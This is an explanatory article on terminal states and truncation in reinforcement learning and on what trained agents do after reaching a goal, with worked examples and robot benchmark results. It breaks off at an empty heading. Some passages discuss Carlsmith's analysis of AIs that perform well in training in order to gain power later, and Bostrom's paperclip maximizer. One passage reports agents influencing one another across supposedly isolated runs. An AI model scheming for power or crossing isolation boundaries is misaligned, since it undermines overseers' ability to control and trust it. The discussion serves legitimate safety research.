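# Terminal states in reinforcement learning and what agents do after reaching their goal

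## What is a terminal state?

In reinforcement learning, a terminal state is one that ends a run of the task, after which no further reward counts. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by numerical feedback on what it does. Many of its tasks have a natural finish, such as checkmate in chess or the exit of a maze. The training software usually stops the run there and starts a new one, so the program gets no practice at acting beyond the finish. If someone later keeps the program running past that point, it will still act, but it is not obvious what those actions show.

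### A robot and a marked square

A wheeled robot has to reach a cross painted on one tile of a 25-tile floor. Its control program is the agent, and everything outside the program, including the floor and the robot's motors, is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as which tile the robot is on, and picks an action, such as driving one tile north. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. In this example, the reward is 1 on the step that brings the robot onto the cross and 0 on every other step.

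A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its actions earn more reward. Training takes many attempts, called episodes. Each episode begins on a starting tile and continues until something ends it. The environment then resets, and the robot returns to a starting tile for the next episode, regardless of how the last one ended.

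The quantity that training tries to raise is the return: the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards discounted. In the notation of Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, the return from step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a robot that arrives on its fourth action has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73, counted from the start. One that dawdles and arrives on its tenth action has 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Without the discount both would score 1, and nothing in the numbers would favor the quicker route.

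The environment also needs a goal condition, which is a test for whether the robot has succeeded. In this example, the test is whether the robot is on the tile with the cross. The goal condition is part of the environment and need not match anything inside the agent. If the cross was in the north-east corner in every training episode, the network may have learned to drive north-east regardless of where the cross is.

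### How a run ends

The robot might reach the cross, or it might fall down a stairwell at the edge of the floor and break. It might also wander until it reaches a limit of 100 steps and the software stops it.

Reaching the cross and falling down the stairs are both terminal states because each ends the task. A terminal state can therefore be a success or a failure, and only the reward distinguishes the two. If the robot is still on an ordinary tile at step 100, the step limit ends the episode even though the task isn't over and the robot could have continued. Researchers call this truncation.

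*Gymnasium* (2024) describes an open-source library, also called Gymnasium, that provides a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. After every action, the environment returns two separate yes-or-no signals, one for termination and one for truncation. According to *Handling Time Limits*, a page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, termination covers task success, task failure and a robot falling over. Truncation covers endings from outside the formal definition of the task, such as an external time limit or a robot going out of bounds.

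Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, at first had a single signal, "done", to show that the environment needed a reset. A separate field recorded the reason, but many people never looked at it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the developers later split the signal. It reports that of the top four results in a July 2022 search for tutorials on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, one handled termination and truncation correctly. The distinction matters because most learning algorithms should include an estimate of future reward when a run is truncated, but not when it terminates.

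Pardo and colleagues distinguish time limits that are part of the task from those used only for convenience in training. In their toy example of the first kind, an agent starts in state A, where waiting gives no reward. Jumping to state B gives a reward of 1, but B has no exit and every further step there gives a reward of −1. Episodes last a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to wait and jump at the last possible moment. The agent can learn this only if it can observe how much time remains. Gymnasium's convention counts reaching this kind of time limit as termination. The final jump is optimal only because nothing after it counts, and it would be the worst thing the agent could have done if the run continued.

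### The absorbing state, and tasks with no end

The formula for the return adds up infinitely many terms, even though an episode ends after finitely many steps. Textbooks handle this by treating the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always yields a reward of zero. For the robot that arrives on its fourth action, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, so the first four terms have the same sum as the whole infinite series.

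The absorbing state is a useful bookkeeping device. Every action in it leads back to the same state and gives zero reward, so no action is better than any other, and standing still is worth the same as spinning in circles. The physical robot, however, is not in an absorbing state. It is on a painted tile with charge in its battery, and if the power stays on, its wheels will turn according to the network's output.

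Tasks that break up into episodes are called episodic tasks. A continuing task has no end. Examples include keeping a chemical process at the right temperature and running a robot with a long working life. The task on the 25 tiles would also be continuing if the environment gave a reward of 1 for every step the robot spent on the cross and never stopped the run. With γ at 0.9, a robot that is about to collect its first such reward and then stays on the cross forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Wandering off lowers the return, so training in this version teaches the robot to stay on the cross after it arrives.

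An observer might describe both versions as "get to the cross". An agent learns the same thing about reaching the cross from either version, but quite different things about what comes afterwards.

Even continuing tasks usually have time limits during training. Pardo and colleagues point out that frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations than one long run would. Ending an episode this way is a truncation, because the task would otherwise have continued.

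### After the goal and after the episode

"After the end" can therefore mean after the agent has met the goal condition (post-goal steps) or after the point where its training runs always ended (post-episode steps). The agent has had no training on post-episode steps.

In the original robot task, the environment ends the episode as soon as the robot touches the cross, so any step after the goal is also a step after the episode. If every episode instead lasted exactly 100 steps, a robot that reached the cross on step 10 would spend the other 90 steps with its goal already met. Those steps come after the goal but are still part of training, and what the robot does in them can affect its reward. A step can also come after the episode without coming after a goal. For a robot that learned to balance a pole in 500-step episodes, step 501 is past the end of the episode, but the task has no goal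 state to reach.

Reaching the goal also need not end the run when the agent decides when to stop. If the robot has an extra action, "declare finished", and only that action or the step limit ends the run, it can reach the cross, check its position, drive around the tile and check again before it declares. All of this happens during training. Many language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools, have roughly this arrangement. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studies how such agents choose when to stop searching and answer.

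Observing what an agent does after an episode ends takes some effort. The Farama Foundation instructs users to reset the environment at the end of every episode, and according to Gym's documentation, calls made after a terminal state could return undefined results. Someone who wants to know what the robot does on the cross may first have to rewrite the environment to give the robot something to do there.

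### Maximizers, satisficers and the paperclip quota

One reason to study what agents do after reaching a goal comes from research on human choice, which distinguishes maximizers from satisficers. A maximizer keeps pushing for more of some outcome, while a satisficer stops once the outcome is good enough, like a person who quits looking at apartments after finding one that will do. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a paper on models of goal-directed choice, a maximizer aims at the single best option, and not having attained it yet plays no role in how it values its choices. A satisficer aims at a range of acceptable outcomes, and its behavior changes depending on whether it has reached that range. If that is right, the period just after reaching a goal is a natural place to look for the difference.

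In the usual illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. Bostrom argues that asking for a fixed number instead, say a million, may not help. Reaching the target gives the AI no reason to "cease activity" unless it has a special kind of motivation or its goal also penalizes plans with very far-reaching side effects.

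The philosopher John Danaher quotes the passage and sets out its reasoning in a 2014 essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. A sensible Bayesian agent, which holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them on evidence, never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, because it has only its senses and memory to go on and either could be wrong. So it makes a few extra paperclips or recounts the ones it has.

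Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and that after its first count it assigns probability ε to having fallen short. The expected utility of halting is then 1 − ε. If a recount would catch and repair a shortfall with probability c, the expected utility of recounting is 1 − ε + cε, which is higher by cε. If ε is one in a million and c is one half, the gain is only one in two million, but that is enough to favor recounting. The recount reduces ε but not to zero, so the same comparison favors another recount. The quota caps the number of paperclips the agent wants, but the agent still maximizes the probability that it has met the quota.

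The conclusion holds only if recounting doesn't reduce the agent's utility. If each recount reduces it by k, the agent stops as soon as cε falls below k, and an agent with other projects would always lose some utility by recounting. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on the book, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill should also make huge investments less attractive. Another proposal is to let the agent rest once it is, for example, 95% sure. According to Danaher, Bostrom answers that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95% in a way a human would find sensible. Danaher does not know what to make of this reply, which arguably addresses a different worry, since an agent might reach 95% by alarming means and still stop there.

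The robot's run ends when the environment's test comes out positive, however certain the robot is that it has reached its goal. Bostrom's paperclip agent is in a continuing task, where nothing outside the agent ever ends the run, so the agent needs its own reason to stop.

If a maximizer carries on after reaching its goal and a satisficer stops, an agent that carries on may seem to be a maximizer. Work on language models already includes a similar interpretation. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) placed models in simple, long-running control tasks to test the common assumption that next-word predictors are safer than persistent optimizers. They describe the failures they found as resembling those of a runaway optimizer.

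The objection is that the reversed argument leaves out how the agent came to act as it does. Bostrom assumes an objective and works out the behavior. Inferring an objective from behavior requires ruling out other causes, and an obvious one for many trained agents is that every training episode stopped at the goal, so the agent never learned what to do next. Its situation after reaching the goal is then off-distribution, meaning unlike those in training. A neural network still produces an action for any input, so the robot on the cross will do something, but its action may show nothing about its objectives. The objection applies equally to an agent that stops, since sitting still on the cross does not show that the robot is content with having arrived.

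Those who find post-goal behavior informative reply that the same network acts before and after the goal, and it keeps whatever training built into it. If an agent finished its job and then devised a new way to get more of the same result, it would be hard to explain that as a continuation of its earlier movement. Most cases are less clear. If an observer sees only that the robot reaches the cross and keeps driving north, the robot may be pursuing something that the cross did not satisfy, or it may be doing what it did on every earlier tile because no episode lasted long enough to teach it to brake.

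## Does training reach actions taken after the goal?

If every episode stops at the goal, training does not directly reach actions taken after it, because the updates use only steps the agent took. But the same network weights produce the agent's actions before and after the goal, so training can determine what the agent does afterwards without scoring it.

### What the update rules cover

Many algorithms learn values, which are estimates of the return the agent can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state. After each step, temporal-difference learning compares the current estimate with a target and moves the estimate some way toward it. For a step that gives reward r and leads to a new state s′, Pardo and colleagues write the target y as

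y = r, if the task terminates at s′

y = r + γv̂(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit

where v̂(s′) is the current estimate of the new state's value. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called bootstrapping. Q-learning, which learns a separate value for each action, uses the value of the best action in s′ in place of v̂(s′).

When a step ends the episode, its learning target is the reward alone and doesn't include the value of the terminal state. The agent never acts from that state, so no update starts there. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), a paper on agents that must remember what they have observed, presents this as reducing what the algorithm has to learn, because it only needs values for histories that have not yet reached a terminal state.

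Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In simplified form, the adjustment follows

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ ], summed from t = 0 to t = T

Here J is the expected return, θ is the network's weights, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action the agent took at step t. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much better that action was than the policy's average in the same state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. The sum stops at T, the last step of the episode, so an action at step T + 1 contributes nothing. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula to train a language model to operate smartphones. This version also sums over the fragments of text the model writes at each step, but its sum over steps still ends at T.

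### A corridor, cut short

A small example illustrates both rules. A corridor has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and the goal is in cell 3. The agent can move left or right, and moving left in cell 0 leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, and γ is 0.9.

Moving right from cell 2 ends the episode, so the target is 1.00. Moving right from cell 1 gives no reward but leads to cell 2, where the best action is worth 1.00, so the target is 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90. By the same reasoning, "right" is worth 0.81 in cell 0. "Left" is worth less because it delays reaching the goal: 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.729 in each of the other two cells. With enough training, Q-learning converges to these values.

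Now suppose the software stops every episode after two steps. Half the episodes start in cell 0 and half in cell 1, and the agent always moves right. From cell 1 it reaches the goal, but from cell 0 it only gets to cell 2 before the cutoff truncates the episode. The agent was one step from a reward of 1, so the target for its last move should be 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90, which is what bootstrapping gives. Code that treats the cutoff as a termination gives a target of 0 instead. The move from cell 1 to cell 2 then has a target of 0.90 in half the episodes and 0 in the other half, so its estimated value settles near 0.45.

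In the Farama Foundation's sample code, the incorrect line multiplies the next state's value by one minus "done", while the correct line uses one minus "terminated". According to the Farama Foundation, Google's TensorFlow Agents library avoided this problem because its environments return a discount factor instead of "done".

The error can change which goal an agent heads for. Pardo and colleagues built a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of -1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as termination always headed for the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the more rewarding goal, even from cells more than three steps away from it.

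Bootstrapping helps only if the estimates are good. Beechey and colleagues found that when a crash or similar outside event interrupted a run in the smartphone experiments, assigning the future a value of zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than bootstrapping did. They suggest that a predictable, pessimistic error may do less harm than an unreliable estimate.

Bootstrapping also doesn't give the agent any practice beyond the cutoff. It substitutes an estimate for the missing steps, and that estimate has to come from other episodes that passed through the same state and continued. Such episodes usually exist when the cutoff is a time limit, which is how simulated robots trained in short episodes can learn to keep moving for much longer. If reaching the goal always ends the episode, no episodes continue past it to provide the estimate.

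### Left running in cell 3

Suppose someone changes the environment so that the episode no longer ends at the goal in cell 3, extends the corridor beyond it, and leaves the trained agent standing there. If the agent stores its values in a lookup table, with one entry for each action in each cell, the entries for cell 3 still hold their initial values, so training has no effect on which action the agent chooses there. Often both entries are zero, and the code's tie-breaking rule determines the choice, perhaps by picking the first action on the list. If the programmer filled the table with random numbers, the agent picks the action with the higher number.

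A neural network uses the same weights to compute the values for all cells instead of storing a separate entry for each, so an update in one cell also changes the values in the others. The simplest stand-in for a network is a straight line for each action, fitted by least squares to the values in the three trained cells.

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right", lookup table | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | starting value |
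| "Left", lookup table | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.81 | starting value |
| "Right", fitted line | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| "Left", fitted line | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In cell 3, the line for "right" reaches about 1.09 and the line for "left" about 0.84, so the agent continues past the goal. In cell 4, the values are 1.19 and 0.88, so the preference for "right" is even stronger. The estimate of 1.09 can't be correct, since the largest possible return in this task is 1. Training doesn't correct it because the target for entering cell 3 leaves out that cell's value.

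Policy-gradient methods can produce the same effect. Suppose the policy computes a score for "right" in cell x as wx + b, and a higher score means a higher probability of moving right. An update that favors "right" in cell x raises w by x times as much as it raises b. If an update in cell 2 raises b by 1, it therefore raises w by 2. The score then rises by 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 in cell 2, and by 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 in cell 3, where the agent never trained.

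The result depends heavily on where the episodes started, even if the goal, reward and algorithm stay the same. Suppose the training corridor had three more cells on the far side of the goal, and half the episodes began there. The values on that side would mirror those on the original side, and the two fitted lines would cross at cell 3, where both actions would have a value of about 0.83. Whichever way the agent broke the tie, it would step off the goal into a cell where it had learned to go back. It would therefore move back and forth across the goal, and an onlooker might think it was guarding the spot.

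### Do real networks follow the line?

Some neural networks extrapolate in roughly straight lines. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained simple networks on various curved functions and examined their predictions outside the range of the training data. The networks were built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Along any direction from the origin, the predictions became nearly straight almost immediately outside that range. The researchers also proved this for two-layer networks under idealized conditions, including infinite width.

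*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the result does not automatically extend to the smooth units common in current networks. One of these is the GELU, which keeps growing in one direction and fades to zero in the other. The measured output of a GELU network diverged on both sides, although the unit's shape suggests that the output would level off on one.

With inputs such as images and text, the predictions may not follow a line. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to drift toward a constant, close to the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms dominated the output. Exceptions included inputs designed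 to fool the network.

In the corridor, the constant that minimizes squared error for each action is the average of its trained values, which is 0.90 for "right" and 0.76 for "left". An agent that fell back on these constants would therefore also walk past the goal. In other tasks the fallback could be quite different. Kang and colleagues trained some of their networks to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is the best choice without seeing the input, so the networks leaned toward it when the input was unfamiliar.

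These experiments all tested prediction, not the behavior of an agent at its goal. It's also unclear how unfamiliar a goal state usually is. To a robot's camera, a tile with a cross on it may look much like the previous tile. If so, the robot is hardly extrapolating and will probably do much the same thing again.

### Discounts, step costs and the price of ending

The reward scheme also affects when and how the agent reaches the goal. A penalty for each step favors getting there quickly, as does discounting. If a physical robot is penalized for every step before the goal and for nothing afterwards, it has no reason to brake, and it may well reach the goal at high speed.

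A penalty for each move produces a similar result in the corridor. Suppose each move earns a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds nothing, and there is no discount. "Right" is then worth −3, −2 and −1 in the three cells, and the fitted line gives 0 in cell 3 and +1 in cell 4. The agent therefore estimates a positive return for moving right from cell 4, even though no reward in this task is positive.

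Setting the value after termination to zero can bias an agent toward or away from ending an episode. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, points out that the true value there cannot be learned, so the programmer has to assume one. If every step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, carrying on forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so an ending valued at zero looks better, even if it is a failure. If every reward is positive, the agent may instead keep putting off an ending that counts as success.

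Kobayashi tested this on a simulated double pendulum that the agent had to keep upright, shifting the rewards so that they were either always positive or always negative. When the value after termination was set to zero, two learning algorithms reached average scores of about 5,500 and 8,700 with positive rewards, but both scored about 36 with negative rewards. Replacing the zero with a deliberately low estimate raised the scores with negative rewards to about 6,000 and 8,100.

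What happens after the goal can change which goal is best. In *Robot Learning Weekly Exercise 6*, a problem sheet for a university course, Toussaint and Hönig (2024) compare a goal that ends the run with one that sends the agent back to the start. Their agent chooses between a short route to a reward a and a long route to a reward b. If the run ends at the reward, the routes are worth γa and γ⁵b. With γ = 0.9, a = 1 and b = 1.6, these values are 0.90 and 0.94, so the long route is better. If the agent returns to the start each time, it can collect the nearer reward far more often. The short route is then worth about 4.7 and the long route about 2.0, so the short route is better.

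### Imitation and pretraining

A policy can also learn by imitation instead of from rewards. It copies a teacher, which may provide actions to copy even after the goal is reached. Toussaint and Hönig discuss a four-legged robot whose developers trained a teacher policy in simulation with full knowledge of the terrain, then trained a student policy to copy it using only the robot's sensors. Because the teacher was a program, the developers could query it for an action in any situation the student got into.

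In principle, a student trained on a teacher's answers can learn what to do after the goal. But if the teacher's own episodes all ended at the goal, its answers about later situations are extrapolations, and the student learns them as if they were proper instruction. Human demonstrations can also continue past the goal. If someone shows a robot arm how to put a cup on a shelf, and the recording continues while the arm withdraws, the robot learns to withdraw as well.

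In pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, language models learn to predict huge amounts of text, including what people write when they finish a job, such as a summary, a sign-off or an offer of further help. A language-model agent therefore has habits it can use after reaching its goal, even if reinforcement learning never scored any steps after that point. Reinforcement learning changes the same weights, so it may strengthen or weaken those habits even if no one intended it.

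### Selection across episodes

The update rules above work within an episode. Some training methods add an outer loop, which compares whole agents over a longer period and keeps the better ones. This can select for behavior that the inner updates discourage.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a minimal test for this. An agent plays a kind of prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice, cooperating or defecting at each step. Defecting raises its reward on the current step by ½, while cooperating raises its reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. The test sets the discount factor to zero, so only the current reward should count. A learner that follows this setting defects and passes the test. The incentive to cooperate, which still exists,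 is then "hidden" from the learner in the paper's terms.

Plain policy-gradient learning almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With this addition, the agents often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the replacements were frequent. Each agent's own updates still pushed it to defect, but agents that had been cooperating were receiving the benefits by the time population-based training compared scores, so it copied them.

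Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared the agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be in the better situation.

The same correlation can distort Q-learning's value estimates even without an outer loop. If the previous choice were cooperation half the time, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would learn to defect. But the agent tends to repeat itself, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and often defects after defecting, for a reward of −½. Its estimates for the two actions can therefore end up close together, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

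To fix this, the researchers moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent collected the benefit of its cooperation. This method, which they call context swapping, brought the cooperation rate down close to that of plain learning, although it could still reach 20% with small populations and very frequent replacement. Context swapping did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further.

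Suppose the wheeled robot began each episode facing the way it had faced at the end of the last one, and an outer loop kept the robots with the best recent scores. Robots that happened to finish facing the middle of the floor would score better in the next episode, so the outer loop would keep more of them, even though the return for a single episode doesn't reward finishing that way. The outer loop would be selecting for behavior before the end of one episode because of its effects on the next. Actions taken after the end of an episode would still not be subject to selection, unless the software let the robot keep moving between episodes.

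### Carlsmith's incentivized episode

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later. This required working out how far ahead training pushes a model to look. In the section *Two concepts of an "episode"*, he distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time within which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Consequences beyond that span do not directly influence the training updates.

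If training ran from January 1 to July 1, 2023, the incentivized episode could last at most six months, because no update could have responded to anything later. It could also be much shorter. Carlsmith reads the experiments by Krueger and colleagues as showing that the incentivized episode can differ from what a developer would call an episode, since some of their agents learned to give up reward now for more reward later. He also imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, with the developers keeping the agent that does best in the last game. A developer might call each game an episode, but this selection would create some pressure to sacrifice early games if doing so helped in the final one.

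As Carlsmith understands it, training a standard language model to predict the next piece of text also encourages internal computation that helps it predict later pieces. A developer who treated each prediction as a separate episode would underestimate how far beyond that episode the training incentive extends.

A model can learn a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode, even though training only pushes it to perform well within that episode. For example, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. It could score just as well, in which case training wouldn't remove the longer-term goal.

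Carlsmith admits that the boundary is hard to define precisely. A human supervisor might predict an action's later effects and reward or penalize it straight away, for instance by marking down the robot for finishing where it will block a doorway tomorrow. Carlsmith leaves such predictions out of his definition, though he notes that they could let short episodes produce a model with long-range aims. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where he posted the section, objected that the whole concept is confused and that some of his conclusions therefore don't follow. The commenter allowed that the practical difference might be slight if it only meant replacing "can't happen, by definition" with "rare". The objection seems fair, because whether training applies pressure beyond its nominal episodes depends on the particular setup rather than on the definition.

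### Resets that leak

The simplest way for training pressure to cross from one episode to the next is through a reset that doesn't restore everything. A reset is perfect and instant in a simulated corridor, but on real equipment it can be slow, incomplete or impossible. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents had influenced one another across separate training and evaluation runs that it had meant to keep isolated.

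The smartphone project shows how this can happen by design. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, which is too slow for large-scale training, so Beechey and colleagues usually return the phone only to its home screen between episodes. Files and clipboard contents can survive into the next task, and a social media post stays online whatever happens to the phone. The researchers regard some of these leftovers as useful practice for the real world. They still reset the phones fully from time to time, because the accumulated changes could otherwise make a small set of tasks trivial.

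A leftover file can help or hinder the next attempt, but that alone doesn't teach an agent to leave things tidy. The effect comes in a later episode, so the current episode's return doesn't include it. The agent can learn from that effect only if something connects the two episodes, such as an outer loop or a reward for the state in which the agent leaves the phone.

Beechey and colleagues tried a version of the latter. They divided some tasks into a setup phase, the main task and a teardown phase, in which the agent has to return the phone to a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it created. The agent has to complete each phase before starting the next. Four of the eight tasks they tested had a teardown phase. The agent got better at teardown over the course of training, and its success on the main tasks stayed about the same as with ordinary resets. In those four tasks, training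 reaches actions taken after the main goal, but the run ends when the teardown is complete, so whatever the agent would do next is untrained.

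## What do trained policies do past the usual end of a run?

Few experiments have kept a trained policy running past the point where its training episodes stopped. In the best known experiments, training episodes ended at a time limit rather than a goal, so the results mainly show how a policy behaves when given extra time. Most evidence about what policies do after reaching a goal comes from robot benchmarks, some of which stop training runs at success but let test runs continue.

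### A hopping robot at the time limit

Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. They trained it with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. An episode ends if the robot drops below a height of 0.7 meters. Otherwise it stops at a time limit, which they set to 300 steps, or about two seconds of simulated time.

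One version of the robot received the remaining time as an extra input. It learned to hop forward efficiently and then, just before the time limit, to throw itself forward and gain a little more distance. The researchers call this a "photo finish" and note that the robot would generally fall if the simulation continued.

A robot that falls normally loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. That loss is large with 200 steps left but almost nothing with three. Near the end, lunging for a little more distance is therefore worthwhile even if the robot is certain to fall. A robot that did not receive the time as an input did not learn to lunge.

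The same paper has a similar toy driving game, in which a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns a reward only if it gets there. At each step, the car has a 50% chance of moving forward one place if it stays in the queue. If it overtakes, it has an 80% chance of moving forward one place but a 10% chance of crashing, which ends the game. With unlimited time, the car could wait in the queue and be sure of arriving, while overtaking all the way would get it there only about 35% of the time. An agent that knew the remaining time learned to overtake when waiting would probably make it miss the deadline. This would look reckless to anyone who didn't know about the time limit.

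### A million steps of hopping

In another experiment, the robot was meant to hop indefinitely. The researchers kept the short training episodes but bootstrapped at the cutoff. These episodes lasted 200 steps according to the paper's introduction, but 300 according to its description of the experiment. In tests, the robot hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. The tests stopped there, so it may have been able to continue for longer.

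The robot had never trained at step 900,000, but it had trained in situations like the ones it met there. Hopping is a cycle, and the robot's inputs did not include a clock, so it could not distinguish a late landing from an early one. Bootstrapping also favored good landings on the last step of a training episode, because a position from which the robot could keep hopping had a higher value than one from which it would fall.

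In the third task, a ball pushes a cube across a walled floor to a target. When the cube touches the target, the agent gets a reward of 1, the target moves to a new random position, and the run continues. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In test runs of 1,000 steps, an agent trained with bootstrapping at the 50-step cutoff reached far more targets than one trained to treat the cutoff as the end of the task.

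This agent continued after reaching a goal, but it always had another one. Each new target put it in much the same position as at the start of an episode, with the cube away from the target. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the agent would do if the target stayed in place with the cube already on it.

### Robots that train until they succeed

Training runs that end at success are common in robot manipulation. *ManiSkill3* (2024) describes a simulator in which robots learn tasks such as pushing a cube to a goal or stacking one cube on another. In the paper's PPO experiments, a run resets as soon as the robot succeeds or fails. This speeds up training by reducing the time spent in what the paper calls "irrelevant states".

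Two other settings keep training focused on the approach to the goal. The developers choose a time limit not much longer than the best solution needs, and their default discount factor is 0.8, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a tenth of its full value.

The *Setup* page of the ManiSkill simulator's documentation describes an evaluation procedure in which early resets are off and every run lasts its full length. A policy trained with early resets must therefore keep acting after it reaches the goal. The software records whether the robot succeeded at any point and whether it was still successful at the final step. The difference between the two success rates is the share of runs in which the policy reached the goal but didn't end there.

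*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) reported both scores for four ManiSkill tasks, using 128 test episodes. The paper compared ManiSkill's built-in rewards with two alternatives. Text2Reward has a language model write reward code from a description of the task. Video2STL, the paper's new method, turns a video of the task into formal rules for which events should happen and in what order, then rewards the robot for following them. All three rewards were tested with the same network, learning algorithm and amount of training.

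With the built-in rewards, the policies succeeded at some point in 81.5% of episodes on average, but only 59.5% of episodes ended in success. In more than a quarter of the episodes where the policies had succeeded, they were no longer succeeding at the final step. The corresponding averages were 85.8% and 67.0% for Video2STL, and 65.0% and 42.3% for Text2Reward.

| Task | Built-in reward: at some point | Built-in reward: at the end | Video2STL: at some point | Video2STL: at the end |
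|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a goal | about 100% | about 84% | 95% | 93% |
| Stack two cubes | 73% | 52% | 98% | 95% |
| Stand a peg upright | 98% | 47% | 59% | 5% |
| Place a sphere | 55% | 55% | 91% | 75% |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages and the other three tasks.

In the stacking task, the policy trained with the built-in reward fell from 73% to 52%, while the Text2Reward policy fell from 98% to 96% and the Video2STL policy from 98% to 95%. Only the reward differed, so the way training episodes ended can't fully explain the loss. A reward that encourages a careful approach or a clean release may leave a more stable stack.

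The peg task shows how much the definition of success matters. ManiSkill counts the peg as upright even if the robot is still gripping it, so the robot may have to keep holding it steady to remain successful. Video2STL's rules also required the robot to let go and the peg to stay still, but the robot often let go too early and the peg fell over. Atasever and colleagues attribute this to their definition of "upright", which allowed the peg to lean past its tipping angle.

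A policy with a large gap can still be the better one. In the sphere task, the policy trained with the built-in reward kept all its successes, while the Video2STL policy lost 16 percentage points. But the Video2STL policy still scored higher at the end, 75% against 55%.

How to interpret the gaps also depends on how the policies were trained. Atasever and colleagues used the PPO code that comes with ManiSkill. If their training runs reset at success, the robots had no practice at keeping a result, but if the runs continued, the robots lost many of their successes despite having practiced.

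### Holding, drifting and undoing

The two scores don't show how a robot lost its result. An arm might drift away from the goal, knock over what it built, or let go of something that was never stable. The scores can also miss a loss, because a robot that topples its stack and rebuilds it before the last step still counts as successful at the end. A robot that first succeeds on the last step has no time to fail afterward.

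*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), which combined learned robot skills into longer tasks, describes a robot undoing its own work. In one task, the robot pushed a drawer closed during a later grasp, and none of its skills for opening the drawer worked from the position its arm was then in. This happened partway through the task, but the same kind of movement could spoil a finished one.

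Another of its tasks was to store a block and leave the drawer open. In one run, the software recorded a success while the block was still falling at about 1.66 meters per second. The researchers meant to require the goal to hold for 300 steps, but this requirement never took effect because their software stopped each run at the first successful step. If a run like this continued and the block bounced out, the lost success would be weak evidence of what the robot did after reaching its goal, because the block had never come to rest.

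Drift can also come from the way a policy controls the robot. In one ManiSkill task, the arm has to hold a cube still at a goal position, which it could not easily do with commands that adjust each joint. For one learning algorithm, the developers switched to commands that adjust the gripper's position, which worked better. A policy that drifts from the goal under joint commands may just have trouble keeping the arm still.

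### When only the first success counts

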